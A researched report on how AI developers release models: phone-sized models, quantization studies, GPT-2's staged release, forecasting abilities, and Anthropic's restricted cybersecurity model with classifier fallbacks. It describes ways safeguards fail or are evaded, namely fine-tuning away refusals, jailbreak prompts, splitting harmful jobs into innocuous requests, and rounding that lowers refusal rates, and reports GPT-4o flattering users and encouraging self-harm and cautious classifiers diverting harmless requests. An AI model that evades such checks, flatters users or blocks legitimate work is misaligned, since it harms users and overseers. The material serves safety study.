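The ceiling applies to writing; reading a prompt is much faster because the chip processes its tokens together. Google's *Gemma 4* page for app developers lists speeds for E2B, the smallest model in the open-weight Gemma 4 family. On a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, E2B read 3,808 tokens a second and wrote 52. At those speeds, the phone could summarize a 3,000-token article in 150 tokens in under four seconds, about three of them spent on writing. Summaries and short replies therefore suit a phone well. The next size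 up, E4B, wrote 22 tokens a second on the same phone. E2B wrote 160 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer.

The calculation for the larger model assumes that it uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) ran a 177-billion-parameter model that uses only about 6.7 billion parameters per token on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. Krause compressed the model to 2.54 bits per parameter, which still left a 56.3 GB file, and kept most of it in the phone's flash storage. Flash is much slower than memory, so the program predicts which experts (the parts of a layer that the model can choose between) the next layer will need, starts loading them early and favours those already in memory. The phone generated 14.1 tokens per second at the start of an answer.

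The average speed fell to 8.8 tokens a second over an 8,192-token answer, probably because the phone got hot and slowed its chip. Krause cooled the phone with a fan for some of the other tests. In an hour on battery without a fan, a more compressed version wrote 29,001 tokens, about 8 a second, while the charge fell from 75% to 40%. At that rate a full battery would last just under three hours, which is acceptable for an occasional question but not for an agent that works all day.

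### The current models

By 2026, top-end phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chips. Most of the models that Google and Apple supply are within that limit.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Tasks its maker describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full | 2 and 4 billion "effective" | Not stated | Checking comments against rules, reading text in images, reminders |
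| Apple's 2025 on-device model | About 3 billion | 2 | Summaries, rewriting, extracting names and other details |
| Apple's AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Not stated | General text and images |
| Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active | Not stated | Spoken voices, dictation |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 2 and 4 billion "effective" | A mix of 2, 4 and 8 in E2B's phone version | Text, images and audio |

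Google builds Nano 4 on the two small Gemma models. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the Fast version comes from E2B and the Full version from E4B. Chou and Chang (2026) say in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Nano 4 is up to four times as fast as earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery.

The "effective" parameter count of the small Gemma 4 models understates how much memory they need. According to Google's overview of Gemma 4, these models also contain large tables, from which each token needs only a few entries. Loading E2B therefore takes 11.4 GB at 16 bits, far more than 2 billion parameters alone would need, and 2.9 GB at 4 bits. A special version for phones takes 1.1 GB. It stores some layers at 2 bits, and *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which tested the model as a maternal-health assistant, lists the full mix as 2, 4 and 8 bits. A laptop can hold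 larger models. At 4 bits, Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model takes 6.7 GB and its 31-billion-parameter model takes 17.5 GB, plus memory for the text of the conversation.

Apple's third generation of models, announced in June 2026, includes Core Advanced, which is too large for a phone's memory. Apple says the model stays in flash storage and the phone loads only the experts likely to be needed. Apple judged flash too slow for changing experts at every token, so the model picks a set when it reads the prompt and changes it only occasionally. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's 20 billion parameters would take up 5 GB of storage, but 4 billion active ones would need only 1 GB of memory.

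### How long small models take to catch up

The best measurement of how far models on personal devices lag behind the frontier covers home computers rather than phones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. It compared frontier models with open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming chip costing under $2,500. With the newest such chip, which can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters, the lag was 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

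Phones are further behind than laptops because they hold about a tenth as many parameters. Apple's compressed model scored 64.4 on MMLU in 2025, more than two years after GPT-4 scored 86.4, though Apple and OpenAI may have run the test differently. MMLU is hard for small models because much of it depends on stored facts.

Krause's work suggests that the gap on phones could shrink quickly. The compressed model scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 90.4% for the original. It fixed 78.4% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, while the original fixed 80.6%. These tests ran on servers that imitated some of the phone's limits. On the iPhone itself, the compressed model completed 45 of 70 tasks in a web browser, two more than the original did on a server. A phone owner who accepts the heat and a 56 GB file can already run a model far more capable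 than the ones Google and Apple supply.

### Why these models can come out early

Developers cite privacy as a reason to run models on the device. Apple lists on-device processing among its privacy protections, and Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reports that Google promotes its phone version of Gemma for privacy, speed and offline use. A plausible inference is that on-device processing also makes an early release easier, because the developer does not have to collect and protect users' requests before launch.

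A company may also have to ration its largest model because server capacity is limited, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it doesn't have to ration a model that runs on its customers' phones. Apple tells app developers that they can use its on-device model free of charge, which is possible because the customer has already paid for the chip. Neither Apple nor Google says that it releases small models sooner because they don't need server capacity.

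The link to phone launches is explicit, and it can delay a model as well as speed it up. Developers could try preview versions of Nano 4 from 2 April 2026, when Chou and Chang promised phones with the finished model "later this year". Li (2026) reported in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that the first of these, Google's Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables, came out in August. Phones with Nano 4 were therefore on sale before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. The phones' schedule explains the date well enough, and Google numbers its Nano models separately, so this order need not mean that Google staged the releases by size.

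Lower capability is probably the first reason outsiders would think of, and it is the least documented. In *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023), Google gave safety checks as a reason to hold back Ultra, but did not say that Nano, released the same day, needed fewer. The inference is reasonable, since a model that can barely write a working program is little help to a hacker. But it depends on how capable small models are at the time, and it leaves out what happens to safeguards on the device.

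### What a developer loses when the model leaves the server

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each request with a classifier, watch accounts for misuse and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why none of these measures works reliably once people can download the weights. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, nobody can monitor use centrally, and copies stay in circulation. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and thousands of models modified this way already exist.

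In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

All these problems apply to Gemma, but only partly to Nano and Apple's models, because Google and Apple do not publish those models' weights and their operating systems control how apps reach the models. The weights are still on the owner's device, so a skilled attacker might extract them, and the developer sees much less of what people ask than it would if the model ran on its servers.

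Offline use has large benefits too. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on Gemma 4. Staff can copy it onto a device from a USB stick or memory card and then use it without an internet connection. The E2B version fits on devices with 4 GB of memory, and answers take about 21 seconds without a graphics chip. But if someone later finds that the model gives dangerous advice about a drug, a clinic without a connection will keep using the old file until somebody brings a new one.

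### Studies of quantization and refusals

Developers usually test the full-precision model, but the phone runs a copy with rounded weights. Several studies have checked whether this copy still refuses harmful requests, and their results conflict.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six open-weight models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Each version responded to the same harmful requests and took the same tests of text quality, and an AI judge labelled the answers. In nine cases, quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90%, and the same nine cases remained.

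The worst losses were in the smallest model. AWQ and GPTQ are two common ways of rounding a finished model to 4 bits.

| Model | Change in refusals with AWQ | Change in refusals with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −62 points | −68 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −23 points | −21 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | −16 points | −12 points |

The pattern fits the idea that small models have less room for error, but three models from two developers are weak evidence for a rule about size. The format mattered at least as much as size. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format popular for running models at home, refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model. Meta made the two Llama models for phones and similar devices and also released its own quantized versions, so the AWQ and GPTQ results apply to copies that others might make.

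Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause by testing three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the main tests registered in advance. In one test, each model received a harmful request and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. An AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of replies from the original Qwen2.5-3B and 24.2% from its 4-bit copy. The increase was larger, at 19 percentage points, when humans labeled the replies, though the margin of error was wide. The other two models showed no significant change.

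In the other test, the models received 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and began their own replies. Only the 4-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed, complying with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm.

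Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original models. Individual sets of random errors moved the results up or down by several points, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. The direction of the change therefore depends on exactly how a particular program rounds a particular model, and neither the number of bits nor the model's general quality predicts it.

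Differences in method help explain why the two studies got opposite results for the same Llama model. Kadadekar used different rounding methods and asked for harmful content directly, while Kaya used jailbreaks. They agree that the Q4_K_M rounding method changes refusals little, and that a developer has to test the exact copy it will ship.

Developers can also quantize the KV cache, a language model's record of the conversation so far, but storing it at very low precision can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them normally, 65.0% with the cache at 4 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 72.8%, 73.1% and 13.4%. Apple's 2025 model keeps its cache at 8 bits, a setting that changed the refusal rate of every model in the study by less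 than 2 percentage points.

All these experiments used open-weight models, not the versions that Google and Apple install on phones. Quantization-aware training may preserve refusals better than rounding a model's weights after training does. Apple's published comparison of its model before and after compression covers knowledge and instruction following, but not refusals.

A refusal rate also measures only how often a model declines to answer, not how good its answers are. A model with 1 billion parameters that stops refusing may answer a question about explosives wrongly or uselessly. Small size therefore still gives some protection against the most technical dangers, but much less against harassment, encouragement of self-harm or bad medical advice, which take little expertise to produce.

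### Updates, narrow tasks and filters on the device

Google and Apple can regain some of the control they lose. On Android, a system component called AICore distributes Nano and serves it to apps, so Google can replace the model on phones it has already sold. In July 2026 the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch (2026) reported that Google had sent a faster version of Nano v3 to the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. Google could send a safety fix the same way.

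A new generation may need newer hardware. Only seven phones supported Nano 4 at the end of August, and *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) warned that owners of older phones might never get the latest features. In April, Google (2026) said that over 140 million devices had some version of Nano. Most of their owners will keep using older versions for years, so Google would have to maintain safeguards for several generations at once.

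Apple also limits the intended uses of its model. Its 2025 report says that the on-device model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and recommends it for jobs such as summarising and extracting details. A narrow task gives users fewer ways to misuse the model. For example, a button that shortens an email has no field for typing a question about poisons, although someone could still put harmful text in the email.

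For apps that allow more open-ended requests, Apple builds filters into the software that connects them to the model. These filters check both the model's inputs and its outputs, and need no server. When Apple finds a problem, it can also add words to an override list so that, for example, a slur in a prompt triggers a warning. A filter on the phone has to be small, and it cannot compare one user's requests with those of thousands of others, which is how a developer might notice an organised attempt at misuse.

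For open-weight models, most of the remaining options involve changing or checking the model itself. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to repair a model's refusals after quantization. Kadadekar suggests a quick check for changes in how a model words its refusals. Among 45 quantized copies, the check cleared 23 and flagged all ten of the worst (the nine above and a borderline case) for full testing. Kadadekar tuned it on those same copies, so it may miss more elsewhere. Neither method can stop a user from deliberately removing the refusals.

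## Releasing smaller models before larger ones

OpenAI devised the practice of releasing a model in order of size for GPT-2 in 2019, so that it could see how people used the smaller versions before it published the larger ones. The version it held back longest had about 1.5 billion parameters, less than half as many as the larger version of Gemini Nano, which Google put on phones four years later.

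### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The largest version could write several coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and it did worse on technical topics.

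OpenAI published the smallest version but withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam.

At this point OpenAI had no schedule for the larger versions. It called the decision an experiment, promised to discuss it publicly again in six months, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It adopted the plan it named staged release only in May, to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects after each stage.

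| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

For the May release, OpenAI weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build similar models, what users were already doing with the smallest model and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train one like it.

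Meanwhile, outside partners studied the versions that the public did not have. Cornell University surveyed how readily people believe machine-written text. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in it, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors of machine-written text still work after someone trains GPT-2 further on a particular subject.

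### What the partners found at each size

In the Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. If credibility had kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of size, the largest model would have scored about 7.3. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model.

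Another Cornell result made OpenAI more cautious. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

Detection got harder as the models grew. By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but at that accuracy most of a detector's flags can be wrong if few of the articles it checks are machine-written. Suppose a website has 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them machine-written, and the detector also classifies 95% of the human-written ones correctly. It would catch 950 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 4,950 human-written ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need an accuracy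 of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 99 human-written articles on the same website.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the largest GPT-2 model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI couldn't monitor a model that people ran on their own computers, and it acknowledged it could not know of every threat.

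### Replications before the last stage

By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a copy of the full-size model. Following OpenAI's example, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, their own text generator, and the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2.

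Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a full-size replication of OpenAI's model in June but then decided not to publish it. The replication was probably not as good as the original. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that his model differed from OpenAI's and that the published test results were wrong, partly because training and test data had been mixed together.

Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling produced the replication that did come out. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how they adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. They published the model in August 2019, arguing that many others could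 also replicate the original and that large language models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text.

OpenAI withheld its largest model for more than two months after the public could download a close equivalent. In November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its staged release plan to give the community a complete test case. Any protection from the delay lasted about six months, from February to August.

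The slow release may even have shortened that period. Jack Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, suspects in *Import AI 375* that it spurred replications because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This can't be checked, but the fall in training costs supports his broader point that such a technology is hard to hold back. He estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to $250 in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the newer cost at around $20.

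### The charge that the caution was publicity

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI had called its model dangerous to get attention. The Next Web quoted researcher Matt Gardner's complaint that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers Gardner knew of had. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that selected news outlets did get limited access to a demonstration.

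Clark replied at the time that OpenAI wanted to start a conversation about how to assess such risks. In August 2019 he gave MIT Technology Review a fuller answer, saying that if researchers ever build an AI with general, human-like intelligence, they will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that where none exist, somebody has to create them.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also reported opinions from outside OpenAI. Cohen, one of the two students at Brown, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.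 Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment.

Cohen's objection is serious, since OpenAI itself found that detectors worked better when it trained them on the larger models' text. OpenAI partly met the need for such text in May, when it published samples without releasing the models.

The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity fits its announcement of GPT-2 better than what it did afterwards. A company that only wanted headlines had little reason to spend nine months working with universities, or to publish findings that counted against release as well as for it. But OpenAI had made alarming claims on thin evidence. Clark conceded in 2024 that it had not done enough experiments to support each of its warnings about misuse. Clark also said that all of those misuses did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models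 that came out years later.

### The argument from small models to large ones

Release by size depends on an inference from each model to the next:

1. A small model has a weaker form of whatever makes the large one dangerous.
2. When the public uses the small model, the developer learns how people misuse it, and others get time to build defences.
3. The developer estimates how much worse the misuse would be with the next size, and decides whether to release it.

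Inferring a larger model's safety from a smaller one's fails if the larger model has a dangerous ability that the smaller one lacks. Nobody misuses a model for a task it cannot do, so a few months without observed misuse may mean that the whole family is safe or only that the small model was too weak. OpenAI's finding of no misuse of GPT-2 has this weakness, although the GPT-2 models were at least close in size, each two to three times as large as the one before.

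A developer that has already trained the large model can test it directly. With GPT-2, for example, Cornell researchers surveyed readers on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released it. Releasing the smaller models first gave OpenAI evidence about how the public would use them and more time before the full release. A developer that is still deciding whether to train the large model has to extrapolate from smaller ones.

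In 2025 OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disagreed about why the company had been cautious with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI wrote that its caution reflected a "discontinuous" view of progress, in which human-level AI arrives in one sudden leap and developers must treat even weak systems with great care. According to Nolan, Brundage, who had worked on the release, wrote that none of the caution had rested on that view, and that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. The release of smaller models before larger ones supports Brundage's account, because the small models would have taught OpenAI little if it had expected abilities to appear without warning.

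The GPT-2 paper also gave some reason to expect gradual change. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that performance across tasks improved log-linearly with model size, so each doubling in size improved performance by roughly the same amount. Results from later, larger models made that pattern look less dependable.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. By this definition, researchers cannot predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, releasing smaller models first gives no warning of them.

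Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the tests. If a task has ten independent steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table applies this to an imaginary family of four models.

| Model | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
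|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 0.1% |
| Small | 70% | 2.8% |
| Large | 90% | 34.9% |
| Largest | 95% | 59.9% |

Researchers who score single steps find steady improvement from the smallest model upward, even when the number of completed tasks stays near zero for the two smaller models and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted earlier results with continuous measures of this kind and found mostly smooth curves.

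This result is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because the harm comes from the completed task. If the ten steps make up a cyberattack, the rise from 2.8% to 34.9% in the chance of completing all ten is a real increase in danger, even if performance on each step improved smoothly. A developer can see the increase coming by measuring the individual steps, but probably not by counting only successful attacks, since the smallest model has a 91% chance of failing all of 100 attempts.

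*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found jumps in performance that remained when the metric changed. It used MMLU and a similar exam in Chinese to compare versions of models saved at different points in training. It scored them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. On this view, the threshold depends on how well a model predicts text, whatever its size. A small model with enough good training can cross it too, so a developer cannot assume that its smallest tier is below the threshold.

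*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to explain by how the models were scored. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of new abilities as disputed. For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a developer can forecast the particular ability it is worried about, and recent work has made some progress on such forecasts.

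### Forecasting large models from small ones

In an early example from 2023, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that the forecast used an average of log pass rates, which improved smoothly even though a larger model sometimes did worse on individual problems.

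Such successes don't extend to every task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Its own experiments suggest that poor tuning is part of the reason small models can be poor predictors of larger ones. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no trend was visible in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, but with 256 combinations, the trend was clear enough to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model accurately.

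That forecast was of loss, which does not directly measure a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal. The GPT-2 models all shared their training data, but the tiers of a commercial family may not, since a developer can make the small ones by distillation or pruning and then refine each tier differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such refinement leads to large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute. A small commercial tier is therefore a poorer guide to the large one than the small GPT-2 was to the large GPT-2.

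Other researchers have tried to improve the forecasting method. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others, so no single formula fits them all. They trained a neural network to predict performance instead. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula.

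Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models expert-written solutions and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them. With this measure, Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy later in training, at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of other methods. An 18-fold increase is roughly enough to train a model four times as large on four times as much text.

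This approach could in principle give early warning of a dangerous ability, because it detects progress before a model first succeeds. However, it would need expert solutions to dangerous tasks, which are hazardous to write and store. Patel and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science and programming. A forecast with a small average error can also miss the one ability that matters for safety. These methods can therefore help a developer decide which abilities to examine, but they cannot replace tests of the finished large model.

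### The order of eight launches

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example closely. The table lists the release order of the models in eight families, and any reason for holding back the most capable model.

| Family | Order of release | Reason for holding back the top model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four sizes, smallest first, February to November 2019 | Risk of misuse |
| Gemini 1.0 | Nano and Pro in December 2023, Ultra in February 2024 | Unfinished safety checks and further training |
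| Claude 3 | Opus and Sonnet on 4 March 2024, the smaller Haiku on 13 March | Not held back |
| Llama 4 | Scout and Maverick in April 2025, Behemoth never | Still in training; later, reports of weak results |
| Gemini 3.5 | Flash in 2026, while the larger Pro was delayed | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol, Terra and Luna together in mid-2026 | Not held back behind smaller tiers |
| Claude 5.5 | Opus in September 2026, then Sonnet, then Haiku | Not held back |
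| Gemini 4 | Argon on 13 October 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November, Neon on 18 November | Work on Carbon's safeguards |

In five of these eight launches, a less capable model came out before the most capable one. Safety clearly explains the order in only one of the five, GPT-2. OpenAI had already finished the largest version when it released the smallest, and published the large model's test results the same day, so it did not delay the release because the model was unfinished. Serving costs don't explain the delay either, because users ran GPT-2 on their own machines. For Gemini 1.0, safety was one of several reasons. Meta had not finished Behemoth when it released its smaller models.

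The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to interpret. Because a cheap model such as Flash needs fewer servers, Google has a commercial reason to release it as soon as it is ready. A safety policy would lead to the same release order, so the order is not evidence that Google has one.

Google only partly followed a smaller-first order with Gemini 4. Argon reached the public four weeks before the more capable Carbon, and Google spent part of that time on Carbon's safeguards. But the small Hydrogen came out after both, so Google could not learn from its public release before deciding on the others. Google restricted who could use Carbon, as OpenAI did at first with all three tiers of GPT-5.6.

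Releasing the large model first also suits developers that use it to make the small ones, as Meta did with Muse Ember. Competition probably encourages this order too, since rivals and customers compare top models, though companies seldom give that as a reason. When a small model comes out first, the large one is therefore more likely to be unfinished or short of servers than held back for safety, as the largest GPT-2 model was. The best evidence of a safety delay is that the large model was already finished when the smaller one came out.

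## Releasing to selected users before the public

A developer that considers a powerful new model too dangerous for public release can give it to selected users first. Recent cases mostly concern cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the programmers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. If programmers get the model first, they can repair some of the flaws before criminals have an equally good tool.

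### The steps of a release by access

A release by access usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer's own staff use the model.
2. The developer chooses outside partners, checks them and sets terms for their use.
3. The partners use the model, often with fewer safeguards than the public will get. The developer keeps records of this use and asks for feedback.
4. The developer builds or adjusts the safeguards for a public version.
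5. The developer decides whether to admit more partners, release the model to everyone or keep it restricted.

Partners such as a bank's security team do legitimate work, so the developer can learn from their requests which harmless tasks a classifier would wrongly block, but much less about how criminals would try to get around it. To learn that, the developer has to pay people to attack its safeguards or wait for the public release.

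### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

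*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted programme through which Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Eleven organisations joined at launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware companies Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Partners could search their own code for flaws, test finished programs and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost.

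Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and improve these safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which was less capable and would do less harm if they failed. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-2, using the smaller versions to learn about misuse before it released the larger ones.

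On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The additions included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few participants in the first group.

### One model in two forms

In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had the full set of safeguards. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones in place. Splitting the safeguards in this way means that a security team doesn't also get help with designing viruses. (Both models were soon unavailable for a time because of US export controls, which a later section covers.)

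In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within a week it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* also noted that Anthropic had gone from limiting the model to a handful of organisations to releasing a public version in under three months. Anthropic had worked on the safeguards throughout that time, so they may have become ready that week. But Anthropic both set the standard and decided when it had met it, and it wanted to release the model quickly.

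### Opus 4.8 as a safeguard

Fable 5 relies on a lower tier for much of its protection. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to distil the model. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic informs the user.

This arrangement works because Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so an attacker who triggers the classifiers gets an answer from a model they could already use. According to Axios, that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student whose harmless chemistry question triggers the classifiers still gets a good answer instead of a refusal.

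Anthropic reported that the fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that the classifiers caught some harmless requests, because it had made them cautious to release the model sooner, but it didn't say how many. Harmless requests probably account for a high share of the fallbacks, because few users attempt misuse. If a million sessions included 50,000 fallbacks and 1,000 real attempts at misuse, then even if the classifiers caught all 1,000, the other 49,000 fallbacks, or 98%, would affect people who meant no harm.

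The classifiers also affect some users much more than the average suggests. A novelist may never trigger them, but Anthropic sent most requests related to biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 was often using Opus 4.8 instead.

By November, Fable's safeguards seemed to reduce its performance less than before, at least on one test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two forms of the current model on a scientific research benchmark, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The benchmark may contain few of the biology questions that trigger the classifiers, so this result doesn't show how much the safeguards hinder a working biologist.

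Falling back to a lower-tier model protects people only while that model is much less dangerous than the top one, and lower tiers improve quickly. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, while the higher-tier Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic now vets users who want the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5 and even Sonnet 5.5. A developer that uses a lower tier as a fallback therefore has to put safeguards on that tier too, or fall back to an older model.

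Classifiers can also miss an attacker who splits a job into many harmless-looking requests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it would use the records only for safety, would not train models on them and would log every time a person viewed them. The records also help it find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

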